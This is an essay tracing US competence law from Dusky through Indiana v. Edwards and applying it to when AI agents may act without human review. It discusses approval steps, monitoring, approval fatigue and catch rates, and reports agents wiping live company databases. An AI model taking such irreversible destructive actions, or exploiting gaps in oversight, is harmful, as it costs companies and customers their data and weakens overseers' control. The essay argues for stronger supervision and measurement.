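# Indiana v. Edwards and AI autonomy: separate competence thresholds for supervised and unsupervised operation

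## Competence, counsel and supervision

Competence is the ability to do a particular task well enough for a particular purpose at a particular time. A person can be competent to do something with help but not alone, like a learner driver who needs an instructor in the next seat. Criminal courts face this distinction when a defendant with a serious mental illness asks to go to trial without a lawyer. In *Indiana v. Edwards* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may require a lawyer for a defendant who is fit to stand trial with a lawyer's help but too ill to conduct the trial alone.

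Many AI systems now run code, send messages and buy things, and the people who build and use them face a similar decision about whether a person should check each step. A system may do good work while an engineer reads everything it produces. The court cases help frame the question of whether that record is evidence that the system can work with nobody reading, or whether working alone needs a test of its own. The comparison is an argument, not law. *Edwards* concerns people on trial under the US Constitution, and no court, regulator or published paper appears to have applied it to AI.

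### What a defence lawyer does

In *Edwards*, the U.S. Supreme Court used a list from an earlier case to describe what conducting a criminal defence at trial involves: organising the defence, making motions (formal requests to the judge, such as to exclude evidence), arguing points of law, helping to question possible jurors, questioning witnesses, and addressing the court and jury. Much of this has to be done quickly. For example, if a witness starts to repeat gossip that the rules of evidence forbid, the lawyer has to object before the jury hears it.

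A defendant with a lawyer has less to do, but still tells the lawyer what happened, suggests witnesses, listens to the testimony and points out what is false in it. The defendant also makes some decisions, including whether to plead guilty and whether to testify.

### The Dusky standard

The legal minimum for this smaller role comes from the case of Milton Dusky, who was 33 when the police arrested him in 1958. The University of Virginia's *Dusky v. United States, 362, U.S. 402 (1960)*, a summary of the case, records an earlier diagnosis of schizophrenia. A federal court found him fit for trial and convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Dusky v. United States* (1960), an unsigned opinion of barely two pages. The justices held, as the government's own lawyer had suggested, that it was not enough for a judge to find that a defendant knew the time and place and had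 some memory of events.

The test for competence to stand trial has two parts. The defendant must have "sufficient present ability to consult with his lawyer with a reasonable degree of ...", and must have "a rational as well as factual understanding of the proceedings against him". A hypothetical defendant might be able to name the charge, the judge and the maximum sentence, but believe that the judge is an actor and that the trial will end with a prize. He would fail because his understanding is factual but not rational. Another defendant might follow the proceedings well but be convinced that his lawyer is poisoning him. He would also fail, because he cannot consult the lawyer rationally.

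The justices applied the word "present" to Dusky himself by ordering a hearing on his current competence, with a new trial if he was found competent. More than a year had passed since his first trial and the psychiatric testimony was ambiguous, so they doubted that anyone could still establish his mental state during it.

The Dusky test assumes that the defendant has a lawyer. It measures whether the defendant can consult that lawyer, so a judge who applies it learns little about whether the defendant could choose a jury or cross-examine a police officer alone.

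### Faretta v. California

Fifteen years later the Court had to decide whether a defendant may refuse a lawyer altogether. Anthony Faretta, charged with grand theft in Los Angeles, asked well before trial to defend himself. He had a high school education, had defended himself once before, and thought the public defender's office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, had too many cases. The judge told him he was making a mistake but provisionally agreed. Some weeks later the judge questioned him on the exceptions to the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand testimony, and on the grounds for challenging jurors. Faretta's answers were patchy, and the judge withdrew the permission. He appointed the public defender, who under California's rules had the final say in all but a few matters of trial strategy, and the jury convicted Faretta.

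In *Faretta v. California* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court set that result aside by six votes to three and recognised a constitutional right of self-representation, also called proceeding *pro se*. Justice Potter Stewart's majority opinion began with the text of the Sixth Amendment, which gives trial rights, such as learning the charge and confronting the witnesses, to the accused personally. The amendment then adds the "assistance" of counsel, and Stewart wrote that "an assistant, however expert, is still an assistant". He called a lawyer whom the state imposes on an unwilling defendant a "master".

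Stewart found support in history too. No American colony he knew of had forced a lawyer on a defendant, and the only English tribunal he found that had done so was the Star Chamber, a royal court notorious for political trials and abolished in 1641. By 1975 the constitutions of 36 states expressly protected self-representation. He also appealed to respect for the individual, arguing that the defendant should decide whether a lawyer is worth having because the defendant is the one who goes to prison if the defence fails.

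The majority in *Faretta v. California* accepted that most defendants would do better with a lawyer, and the Court had written in 1932 that a layman needs "the guiding hand of counsel at every step". The majority still held that Faretta's weak grasp of hearsay was irrelevant, because the competence he needed was the competence to choose. A *waiver of counsel*, the decision to give up the right to a lawyer, must be voluntary, and the defendant must know the dangers. Defendants who then represent themselves badly cannot appeal on the ground that their defence was ineffective. The judge may end self-representation if the defendant deliberately disrupts the trial, and may appoint *standby counsel*, a lawyer who waits in reserve.

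Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting, saw nothing "desirable or useful" in letting every accused person, however uneducated, insist on defending himself. He added that Faretta had never complained about how his appointed lawyer ran the case.

Under *Dusky*, a judge assesses whether the defendant can work with a lawyer, and under *Faretta*, whether the defendant has made an informed choice to do without one. Neither test measures whether the defendant can do the lawyer's tasks. This question hardly arose in Faretta's own case because the justices considered him literate and competent.

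### Agents, supervised and unsupervised

An AI *agent* is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. A chatbot without tools returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Developers make an agent by connecting the same kind of model to a web browser, a file system or a company's software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". The agent works in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

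Some definitions of "agent" include independence. In the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, an agent plans and acts "with little to no human oversight". That is awkward here because the same agent can run under close oversight one day and none the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Autonomy is high when the agent decides and executes on its own, and low when it pauses often for approval. An agent's *permission*, meaning how far its operator allows it to act alone, can therefore change while its abilities stay the same.

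Suppose a shop stores each customer's address in two places, and an engineer asks an agent to write a database change that merges them and deletes the old copy. In one arrangement, the agent writes a draft. The engineer reads it, tries it on a spare copy of the data, notices that it would lose every address from before 2019, asks for a correction and runs the corrected version herself. In the other arrangement, the agent has the password to the live database and runs the change as soon as the code is ready.

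Running the change requires abilities that drafting it does not. The agent has to know which database it is connected to, whether a recent backup exists, whether other programs are using the old addresses, and when to stop and ask. Even correct code can wreck a business if it runs on the wrong database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, described how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it. The backups saved only part of the data. A few months earlier, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

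In cases like these, the company and its customers bear the loss. Stewart argued that a person should be free to go without help because that person will suffer the consequences, so his argument doesn't support letting an agent work without supervision.

In *supervised operation*, an overseer, either a person or an automatic check, reviews the agent's actions in time to stop them. In *unsupervised operation*, the actions take effect before any overseer reviews them. In practice there are several arrangements, and the database example shows how they differ.

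| Arrangement | What happens to the database change | Can the engineer stop a bad one? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The agent shows the change and waits for her answer | Yes, if she reads it properly |
| Monitoring with power to interrupt | The agent runs the change while she watches | Only if she is quick enough |
| Review afterwards | The agent runs the change and she reads the log later | No, she can only repair the damage |
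| None | The agent runs the change and nobody looks | No |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for the human's role. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Oversight can also start before the agent acts. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set limits on their agents in advance and planned with them, and also watched the agents work and checked the results.

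Whether an arrangement counts as supervision depends partly on the action. The power to interrupt would probably not have saved the database that Cursor wiped, because nine seconds gives someone watching a screen very little time to understand what is happening and press stop. Review afterwards is adequate for a spelling correction but useless for a deletion without a backup. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking only after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends different rules for different actions. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a later check, while high-impact actions generally call for a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval, and the agent should prefer drafts and dry runs where it can.

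Commercial products already vary the level of supervision by task. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require active human supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks.

Overseers are not always attentive. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners reported letting an agent run with little active monitoring, and some interviewees said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both warned of approval fatigue, in which users who see many confirmation requests begin to approve them without looking. Even an attentive overseer may contribute less than hoped. *Data Governance for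 Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and they tended to anchor on it. The participants were judging a number rather than an agent's actions, so the result applies only loosely to overseeing agents, but it is a reason to measure an overseer's contribution before relying on it.

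An agent's good record under supervision reflects the engineer's work as well as its own. Let *p* be the share of the agent's proposed changes that would destroy data, and let *c* be the *catch rate*, the share of those dangerous changes that the engineer stops. The share that gets through is *p*(1 − *c*). If, to use invented figures, 20 changes in every 1,000 are dangerous and the engineer catches 90% of them, two reach the live database. Without her, all 20 do, although the agent is no worse than before. A company that wants to know how the agent would perform alone therefore has to find *p*. Counting errors in drafts will not fully measure it, since an agent that only drafts never has to pick the right database.

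### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a measured level of ability at which the rules for a system change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes "risk thresholds", often defined by a model's test results, that trigger a specific action when an AI system crosses them. In its example, a developer or government might treat a system as unacceptable if it can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks.

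In that example, greater ability brings tighter rules because the ability itself is dangerous. A threshold for working alone would usually loosen the rules as ability grows. The shop might let its agent only draft changes to live data until it had completed several hundred changes on a realistic copy of the system, with nobody correcting it and the wrong database within easy reach. An agent could pass this test and still need tighter rules under the first threshold, because the skill that lets it work without help could also let it do serious harm if someone misused it.

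Any such result also applies only to the time of the assessment, as a finding of competence did for Dusky. Developers replace models and change the tools around them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluators record the system version, environment and success criteria, because the outcome can depend heavily on the configuration. If the shop's agent earned its permission in March with one model and a read-only backup tool, the result is weak evidence about the agent running in June with a new model and the power to delete backups.

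## Indiana v. Edwards: fit to stand trial but not to run the defence

Before *Indiana v. Edwards*, the Supreme Court had considered a defendant's mental competence and self-representation together only once, in the case of Richard Moran, who wanted to dismiss his lawyers so that nobody would argue against a death sentence.

### Godinez v. Moran

In August 1984 Moran shot and killed a bartender and a customer in a Las Vegas saloon and took the cash register. Nine days later he killed his former wife, shot himself in the abdomen and tried to slit his wrists. He called the police to his hospital bed and confessed. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Godinez v. Moran* (1993), he at first pleaded not guilty, and two psychiatrists found him competent to stand trial, though both had considered only a trial at which he would have a lawyer.

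Prosecutors then announced that they would seek the death penalty. That November Moran asked the judge to let him dismiss his lawyers and plead guilty. He wanted to keep out mitigating evidence, meaning facts about his life or state of mind that might have persuaded a court to spare him. The judge warned him of the dangers of representing himself and questioned him. Moran mentioned that he was taking medications, and the judge did not ask which of them he was on, though there were four. When the judge asked whether he had killed his former wife deliberately, Moran answered that he had pulled the trigger on purpose but had not planned to do it. The judge explained what "deliberate" meant and asked again, and Moran said yes. He went to his sentencing hearing without a lawyer and called no witnesses, and three judges sentenced him to death.

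Years later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Nevada courts had used the wrong test. It required a higher level of mental functioning to give up constitutional rights than to stand trial. A defendant giving up those rights had to be capable of "reasoned choice" among his alternatives. Someone who could follow the evidence and answer his lawyer's questions might still fail this test if he was too depressed to weigh the reasons for staying alive.

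The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, doubted that "reasoned choice" differed much from the "rational understanding" *Dusky* already required. Even if it did, he saw no need for a higher standard. A defendant who goes to trial with a lawyer may have to decide whether to testify, give up a jury or challenge the prosecution's witnesses. Thomas thought pleading guilty was no more complicated than all those decisions together, and that giving up a lawyer took no more mental ability than giving up other rights.

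Moran's lawyers had argued that a person who represents himself needs greater powers of comprehension and judgement than a person with a lawyer. Thomas replied that this was irrelevant, because the defendant needs "the competence to waive the right, not the competence to represent himself".

The judge must also check that the waiver is knowing and voluntary, which a footnote reproduced on FindLaw distinguishes from competence. Competence is the ability to understand the proceedings. A waiver is knowing and voluntary if the defendant actually understands this particular decision and nobody has forced it on him. For example, an intelligent defendant who hasn't been told the possible sentence is able to understand the decision but does not yet understand it.

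Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, argued that the psychiatrists' finding was no longer relevant once Moran had no lawyer, because they had assumed he would have one. Being competent to play basketball, he wrote, does not make someone competent to play the violin. He also refused to separate the choice to represent oneself from doing it, since a defendant who waives counsel has to represent himself. He compared a defendant who chooses to conduct a defence despite being utterly incapable of it with a person who jumps out of a window believing he can fly.

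Thomas was right that deciding and doing are different abilities, since a person can make a sensible, informed decision to attempt something and then do it badly. But for the same reason, a finding that Moran could make the decision was no evidence that he could conduct a trial. No court had assessed whether Moran, whom Nevada executed in 1996, could do that. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, objected to multiple standards because judges would struggle to tell them apart and might not know which one to apply if a defendant changed his plea halfway through a trial. The majority nevertheless left states free to adopt standards "more elaborate" than *Dusky*.

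### The case of Ahmad Edwards

In July 1999 Ahmad Edwards stole a pair of shoes from a department store in Indianapolis. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *Edwards v. State* (2007), a store security officer confronted him on the street, and Edwards fired three shots. One grazed the officer's back and another hit a bystander in the ankle. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, battery with a deadly weapon, criminal recklessness and theft.

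Edwards had schizophrenia, and nearly six years passed before his first trial. In August 2000, after the first competency hearing, the court found him unfit to stand trial and sent him to a state hospital. Doctors there reported seven months later that he had improved. His lawyer asked for another evaluation, and after a second hearing, in March 2002, the judge found him fit. The lawyer asked again, and at the third hearing, in April 2003, a psychiatrist testified that Edwards could understand the charges but that his delusions made it "impossible for him to cooperate with his attorney". He therefore met only one half of the *Dusky* standard. In November 2003 the court found him unfit again and returned him to the hospital, which reported in 2004 that he was fit.

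Just before his first trial began in June 2005, Edwards asked to represent himself, complaining that his lawyer had not prepared properly and was not sharing legal materials. The judge found that he was giving up his right to a lawyer knowingly and voluntarily, and tested him on the law. Edwards correctly explained how lawyers question possible jurors and described the basic steps for getting a videotape admitted as evidence, but he could not say what various rules of evidence covered when the judge gave only their numbers. He also said he would need more time to prepare. The judge refused the delay and therefore refused to let him represent himself. Edwards went to trial with a lawyer, and the jury convicted him of recklessness and theft but could not agree on attempted murder and battery.

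The state decided to retry him on those two charges, and in December 2005 he made his second request, this time without asking for a delay. He explained that his lawyer wanted to defend the attempted murder charge by arguing that he had not intended to kill anyone, while he wanted to argue self-defence. The judge referred to the long series of psychiatric reports and found Edwards fit to stand trial, but declined to find him "competent to defend himself". The lawyer argued lack of intent, and the jury convicted Edwards on both charges. He was sentenced to 30 years, according to *Competency to Stand Trial and to Waive the Sixth Amendment Right to Self-Representation* (2008), a case note in a psychiatry journal.

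Edwards appealed, and an Indiana appeals court ordered a new trial. The Indiana Supreme Court agreed in 2007, although it considered the trial judge's view of Edwards at least reasonable. It read *Faretta* and *Godinez* to mean that any defendant who is competent to stand trial may represent himself. Indiana then asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether the Constitution required that.

### What the Court decided

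On June 19, 2008, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Indiana. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion permits states to insist on a lawyer for defendants who meet the *Dusky* standard but whose severe mental illness leaves them "not competent to conduct trial proceedings by themselves".

States may require a lawyer for a *gray-area defendant*, one who meets the *Dusky* standard but may lack the mental capacity to conduct a trial. They don't have to, so Indiana can require a lawyer while another state lets the same person go ahead alone. The ruling covers only severe mental illness, so a mentally healthy defendant who knows no law and argues badly keeps the right to self-representation established in *Faretta*.

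The majority set no test for deciding which defendants are too ill, and did not rule on whether the trial judge had been right about Edwards. They sent the case back to Indiana. In *Ahmad Edwards v. State of Indiana* (2009), the Indiana Supreme Court held that the record supported a finding that he was too ill to conduct the trial, so refusing his request had not violated his rights and he did not get a new trial.

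Breyer gave two reasons why *Godinez* did not settle the matter in Edwards' favour. First, Moran had wanted to plead guilty, so his ability to conduct a defence at trial was not at issue, whereas Edwards wanted to contest the charges before a jury. Second, Nevada had let Moran represent himself, and a ruling that a state may allow this does not determine whether a state may refuse it.

The second reason is stronger. As Blackmun pointed out in 1993, Moran still needed a defence after pleading guilty, because judges had yet to decide whether to sentence him to life in prison or death. A lawyer could have called witnesses at that hearing, and Moran called none. But he had asked to stay silent, and nobody had to decide whether he could question a witness or speak to a jury.

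In a brief supporting neither side, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued to the U.S. Supreme Court that a defendant who has no lawyer and is too ill to present a reasoned defence is not competent to be tried at all. As an alternative, it asked the justices to let states appoint lawyers for ill defendants whose competence depends on having one. The majority's rule is close to this alternative. In such cases, competence depends partly on the defendant and partly on the help available.

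### The Court's reasons

Breyer began with precedent, which he thought pointed only "slightly" towards his conclusion. *Dusky* and *Drope v. Missouri* (1975) both assumed that the defendant would have a lawyer, and *Drope* also required the defendant to be able to help that lawyer prepare. A defendant without a lawyer is in a different situation. The state court decisions the *Faretta* majority had relied on were also consistent with a limit for mental illness, and at least two of them had adopted one.

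His next reason was the nature of mental illness, which varies in severity between people, changes over time in the same person and affects some activities more than others. Edwards' history illustrates the changes over time. On the last point, the majority relied on a brief from the American Psychiatric Association. According to the brief, a person with symptoms such as disorganised thinking, poor concentration, difficulty in expressing themselves and anxiety may manage the smaller role of a defendant with a lawyer but not the larger role of a defendant without one.

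For example, a defendant who can concentrate for ten minutes may be able to tell his lawyer during a break that a witness has the date wrong. He may not be able to concentrate long enough to cross-examine that witness for an hour while remembering what three earlier witnesses said. Breyer also reproduced part of a document Edwards wrote, titled "Defendant's Version of the Instant Offense". The extract describes a plan for a youth programme that "became a diplomatic act", and does not mention the shoes or the shooting.

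Some research supported the claim that a person can have one legal ability and lack another. Breyer cited studies that found understanding, reasoning and appreciation of the charges to be separable and "somewhat independent". But when Justice Antonin Scalia asked at the U.S. Supreme Court's hearing in March 2008 whether any study showed how accurately psychiatrists could predict that a defendant would be able to defend himself, Edwards' lawyer, Mark Stancil, knew of none. So the justices had some evidence that standing trial and conducting a defence require different abilities, but less evidence that anyone could reliably measure the second.

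Another reason was dignity. Earlier cases had justified self-representation partly as respect for the defendant's dignity and autonomy, but Breyer wrote that when a defendant lacked the mental capacity to conduct a defence, the result was "at least as likely to prove humiliating as ennobling".

Finally, the majority wanted trials to be fair and to look fair. A defendant who cannot put his case may go to prison for something he did not do. Even if the verdict is right, people who watch an obviously ill man defend himself may lose confidence in the courts. At the hearing, the federal government's lawyer, Michael Dreeben, cited Colin Ferguson, who represented himself at his murder trial in New York. Ferguson told the jury that he faced 93 counts because the year was 1993, and that in 1928 there would have been 28.

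These arguments could also be made against self-representation in general, and Indiana did ask the Court to overrule *Faretta*, but the majority refused. Breyer cited research by the law professor Erica Hashimoto, who found that only about 0.3% to 0.5% of defendants represented themselves and that those facing felony charges in state courts appeared to be acquitted more often than defendants with lawyers. These findings gave the majority little reason to think that unfair trials were common, though they don't show that going without a lawyer helps, since people with strong cases may be more willing to try it. About 20% of the self-represented felony defendants in Hashimoto's federal sample had been ordered to have competency evaluations, and Breyer suggested that most of the unfair trials might be in that group.

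### Why the Court rejected Indiana's test

Indiana proposed that a judge could refuse self-representation if the defendant "cannot communicate coherently with the court or a jury". The majority declined to adopt this standard because it was uncertain how the standard would work in practice, but it did not go into detail. The difficulties are clearer from the hearing.

Chief Justice John Roberts asked about a defendant who could explain coherently that Martians had committed the crime. Indiana's lawyer, Thomas Fisher, replied that such a person might not meet even the *Dusky* standard. Ferguson's remark about the 93 counts was also easy to follow. Dreeben added that a defendant might speak clearly but be unable to remember from one day to the next what had happened at the trial. A test of coherent speech would miss him. It could also wrongly exclude some defendants. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg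 asked about those with speech impediments or little English, and Fisher said courts could help them in other ways, such as by providing an interpreter.

Scalia had a more basic objection to testing anyone in advance. "Why not wait to see?" he asked. The judge could let the defendant begin and bring in a lawyer if the trial turned into a farce, so that no defendant would lose a constitutional right because of a prediction that might be wrong.

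Justice David Souter replied that by the time the standby lawyer had to take over, "the damage is done". The jury would already have heard everything the defendant had said, and the judge might have to restart the trial with new jurors. Stancil thought this very unlikely, because judges can cut off improper statements within seconds. But he also maintained that a defendant who made no sense could carry on as long as he did not disrupt the trial. Under that rule, the standby lawyer would never take over from a defendant who was polite but hopelessly confused, even though such a defendant may need help most.

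### Scalia's dissent

Scalia dissented, joined by Thomas, who had written *Godinez*. Scalia thought the majority had misunderstood the purpose of the right to self-representation. He read "dignity" in the earlier cases as "being master of one's fate rather than a ward of the State", not as protection from looking foolish, and thought a defendant loses that dignity when a judge overrules his informed choice for his own good. The Constitution lets a defendant plead guilty and offer no defence, so in Scalia's view it must also let him offer a poor one.

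Scalia also rejected the appeal to fairness. The Sixth Amendment's rights exist to make trials fair, but a court may not take one away because it thinks the trial would be fair anyway. For instance, a state cannot use testimony from a witness the defendant had no chance to confront just because the testimony is reliable. Scalia thought the right to present one's own defence deserved the same protection.

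This argument was stronger because Edwards and his lawyer disagreed about the defence. A lawyer who runs a defence has wide authority, including the power to decide not to call or cross-examine a witness, and the client has to live with the consequences. Scalia accepted this when the client has agreed to have the lawyer, but Edwards had not agreed. He wanted to tell the jury he had acted in self-defence, and the jury convicted him after hearing a different argument from a lawyer he had tried to dismiss. Scalia thought Edwards would probably have been convicted anyway, but had still lost the chance to make his own case. When Edwards tried to raise the matter in court, the judge told him his attorney would speak for him from then on. Scalia called this "the epitome of both actual and apparent unfairness".

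He also described a more capable defendant than the one in Breyer's opinion. Some of Edwards' written motions were incoherent, but others were intelligible, including one to dismiss his lawyer and one for a trial transcript. He spoke more clearly in court than he wrote. In 2004, the year Edwards apparently first received antipsychotic medication, a psychiatrist reported that his thinking was coherent and his speech easy to understand. The trial judge never explained exactly which abilities Edwards lacked.

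Scalia complained that the ruling was "extraordinarily vague". The majority had rejected Indiana's test without replacing it. Without a clear test, a judge with an ill defendant has a good reason to appoint a lawyer, because a trial with lawyers on both sides is quicker and easier to run. Justice John Paul Stevens, who joined the majority, had raised the same worry at the hearing. Fisher answered that judges would also worry about a higher court reversing them. That is some protection, but less when the higher court has no clear test either.

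The law professor Michael Dorf replied to Scalia in *A Fool For a Client* (Dorf on Law, 2008). He agreed that forcing an unwanted lawyer on someone is harsh, but asked whether it was harsher than sending him to prison. He argued that the defendant's larger interest is in a fair trial. He recognised that this argument goes further than the ruling. Sane people without legal training don't know how to authenticate evidence or when to object to it, and Dorf thought most recent law graduates couldn't conduct a trial competently either. If the aim is a competent defence, it is hard to see why only the mentally ill should have to accept a lawyer. To explain this, the majority has to rely on the right of self-representation, which makes a lack of legal skill the defendant's own business. Severe mental illness is different because it can leave a person unable to present even the defence he has chosen.

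### Three questions about an AI agent

The cases leave a judge with three separate questions: whether the defendant can work with a lawyer, whether the defendant is able to make the decision to go without one and makes it freely and with understanding, and whether the defendant can conduct the trial alone. In 2005, the trial judge in Edwards answered yes to the first two and no to the third. The Indiana Supreme Court treated the first two answers as enough for Edwards to represent himself, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may also ask whether a defendant can conduct the trial alone.

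The same questions arise for the shop whose agent writes changes to a customer database. The agent may produce good changes while an engineer reviews them. Whether it could make them safely without review is a separate question, and so is whether the shop has good grounds to end the review.

With an AI system, a user or company usually decides to drop the help, so the model waives nothing when a manager switches off the approval step. Whether the decision is sound therefore depends on what the manager knows, such as how often the engineer has had to correct the agent and whether there is a backup. The agent's report that it is ready to work alone is at most evidence for the manager to check. How well informed the manager is does not determine whether the agent can in fact work alone. Some agents decide for themselves when to ask for approval, and their judgement about when they need help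 is then one of the abilities to test.

| In court | With an AI agent | How the roles differ |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Model | The defendant faces the punishment, while the company and its customers bear the cost of the model's mistakes |
| Defence lawyer | Overseer | The lawyer does most of the work, while the overseer usually checks work that the model has done |
| Judge | Whoever grants permission, such as a manager or regulator | The judge rules on someone else's request, while a company may be approving its own |

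The difference between the lawyer and the overseer weakens the comparison in one respect. Edwards never questioned a witness while he had a lawyer, so his behaviour as a client gave the judge little direct evidence of how he would question one himself. A supervised agent may write and run hundreds of database changes, so its record is much better evidence of how it would work alone, provided the company also counts the mistakes the engineer caught.

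Some of the Court's reasoning carries over to AI because it is about evidence rather than rights. Passing a test that assumes help is present does not show what happens without it. Breyer's point that abilities vary by task and over time also applies, but the research he cited was on people, so a company needs its own measurements to know whether its agent can be good at coding but bad at recognising a live database. The majority preferred to rely on a judge who had watched Edwards for years. Similarly, an engineer who has reviewed the agent's work on this database knows things that a general test score does not include.

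Souter's answer to "wait to see" applies most directly to the agent. The shop can reasonably let the agent try changes it could undo in a minute, but it has to test the agent before letting it delete anything without a backup.

The argument about dignity and Scalia's reply to it both depend on the defendant being a person with a right to choose. A company that keeps an engineer in charge of a model does not override any such right. The concern for a fair trial applies only in part. Customers have an interest in not losing their data, much as a defendant has an interest in not being wrongly imprisoned, but the duty to give the accused a fair hearing is specific to criminal trials. A company also has no reason to copy the distinction between mental illness and lack of skill, which protects a person's right to defend himself badly. Losing a database does the same harm to customers even if the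 agent was merely inexperienced with it.

Scalia's warning about vague standards applies to AI agents too, but the incentive is the opposite. A judge saves trouble by insisting on a lawyer, while a company saves the engineer's time by letting the agent work alone. If nobody has written down what the agent must show first, the company is likely to give permission too easily.

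## How courts have judged self-representation since 2008

After *Indiana v. Edwards*, each state had to decide whether a defendant who wants to conduct his own trial must meet a higher competence standard than *Dusky* and, if so, what that standard should be. *How Experts Advise Evaluating Pro Se Competence 15 Years Post-Edwards* (Im and Witherell, 2023) cites a count of the 50 states by Patton and colleagues, in which 10 states used the *Dusky* standard for self-representation as well, 28 had adopted a higher standard or said they were willing to, and 12 had not addressed the question.

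Probably fewer than 28 states have a test that a judge can apply, since some of the 28 have only expressed willingness to adopt one. The legal scholar E. Lea Johnston counted 20 states whose standards are so vague that a judge may or may not consider how well the defendant communicates. Seven had made communication part of the standard, although the *Edwards* majority had declined to adopt Indiana's test of coherent speech nationwide.

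### States that kept the lower standard

In *State v. Barnes*, the Supreme Court of South Carolina refused to require more competence of a defendant who gives up a lawyer than of one who gives up another trial right, such as the right to a jury. This follows *Godinez* and makes sense if the only issue is the decision to give up the right. But a defendant who gives up a lawyer also has to do the lawyer's work, while one who gives up a jury has nothing more to do because the judge decides the case instead.

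In *People v. Davis*, the Supreme Court of Colorado overruled an appeals court that had written a new standard based on *Edwards*. Colorado's existing test had two parts. The defendant had to be competent to give up a lawyer, which meant being competent to stand trial, and had to do so knowingly, intelligently and voluntarily. The court thought this test gave judges enough room to consider mental illness. That is probably true when the illness affects the decision, for example if a defendant dismisses his lawyer because he believes the lawyer is a spy. But a defendant with a sensible reason for representing himself could pass both parts even if he can't follow an afternoon of testimony.

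Berger (2016), in *The Aftermath of Indiana v. Edwards*, argues that states should not have this choice. He reads the *Edwards* majority as relying mainly on the need for a fair trial, which is part of due process, and no state may opt out of due process. On that reading, a judge must appoint a lawyer if the trial would be unfair when a gray-area defendant conducted it alone. Berger concludes that *Edwards* silently overruled *Godinez*.

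Courts have read *Edwards* narrowly. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected an appeal by a defendant, Kirsch, who argued that the trial judge should have applied *Edwards* rather than *Faretta* to his request to represent himself. The court replied that *Edwards* "merely permits, but does not mandate" a refusal. On this reading, a judge can let a very ill defendant represent himself without violating *Edwards*, but wrongly refusing a request violates the defendant's rights. The risk of reversal therefore pushes judges toward granting requests, whereas Scalia had worried that they would appoint lawyers too readily to save themselves trouble.

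The appeals that Im and Witherell describe fit this pattern. Blume and Clark reviewed 39 of them, and in most the higher court upheld the trial judge's decision to let the defendant represent himself, even in some death penalty cases and some cases of severe mental illness. Blume and Clark would forbid self-representation in all death penalty cases and for people with certain diagnoses, such as schizophrenia. A ban by diagnosis would be easy to apply, but it does not account for Breyer's point about how much mental illness varies. It would have barred Edwards from representing himself even in 2004, when a psychiatrist found his thinking coherent.

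Other countries give judges more freedom. In England and Wales, according to *Beyond Legal Rights*, a judge may appoint a lawyer to assist or represent a defendant when the interests of justice require it. That test is broad enough to cover a sane defendant who lacks the skill to defend himself, though in the United States he would have the right to represent himself under *Faretta*.

### What a higher standard might measure

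The U.S. Supreme Court had not set a test for competence to represent oneself, so psychiatrists and legal scholars tried to write one. Kaufman, Knoll and colleagues (2011), in *Survey of Forensic Mental Health Experts on Pro Se Competence*, began with the McGarry criteria, a checklist of 13 abilities that evaluators use to assess competence to stand trial. They left out the two that concern the defendant's dealings with a lawyer. They invited 300 experts to rate whether a self-represented defendant needed the same level of each remaining ability as a defendant with a lawyer, a somewhat higher level or a much higher one, and 68 replied.

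About half of respondents (51.5%) wanted a much higher level of ability to plan a legal strategy. Slightly fewer wanted it for appraising the available defences (45.6%) and for questioning and challenging witnesses (44.1%). Most thought the ordinary level was enough for understanding the charges (61.8%) and the roles of the people in court (69.1%). Kaufman and colleagues analysed the answers statistically and found two groups of abilities, which they called "defendant capacity" and "lawyering capacity".

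The two groups resemble the two roles Breyer described, but they come from experts' opinions, and the survey did not test whether real defendants have one set of abilities without the other. More than three quarters of the experts did not reply, and, as Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge, members of their profession have an interest in testifying about such questions.

Johnston divides the work differently, between controlling a defence and conducting it. To control a defence, a defendant has to understand the prosecution's case, think of possible responses and choose among them. To conduct it, the defendant has to communicate coherently with the judge, the jury and the witnesses. A defendant who could control a defence but not conduct it would keep control of the case, and the court would provide an interpreter or another helper. Johnston has in mind people with speech impediments, tics,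 very soft voices or strong accents.

Her division might have helped Edwards, who disagreed with his lawyer about which defence to use. If he could choose a defence rationally but not present it, the court could have let him choose and had a lawyer present it. This would have met much of Scalia's objection, though it is uncertain whether Edwards could choose rationally.

People who use AI agents usually make the decisions themselves and have the agent carry them out. For example, the shop's engineer decides to merge the two sets of addresses, and the agent writes the change and perhaps runs it. An agent that follows such instructions reliably may still choose badly when nobody has told it what to do, so the shop would have to test its ability to make decisions separately from its ability to carry them out.

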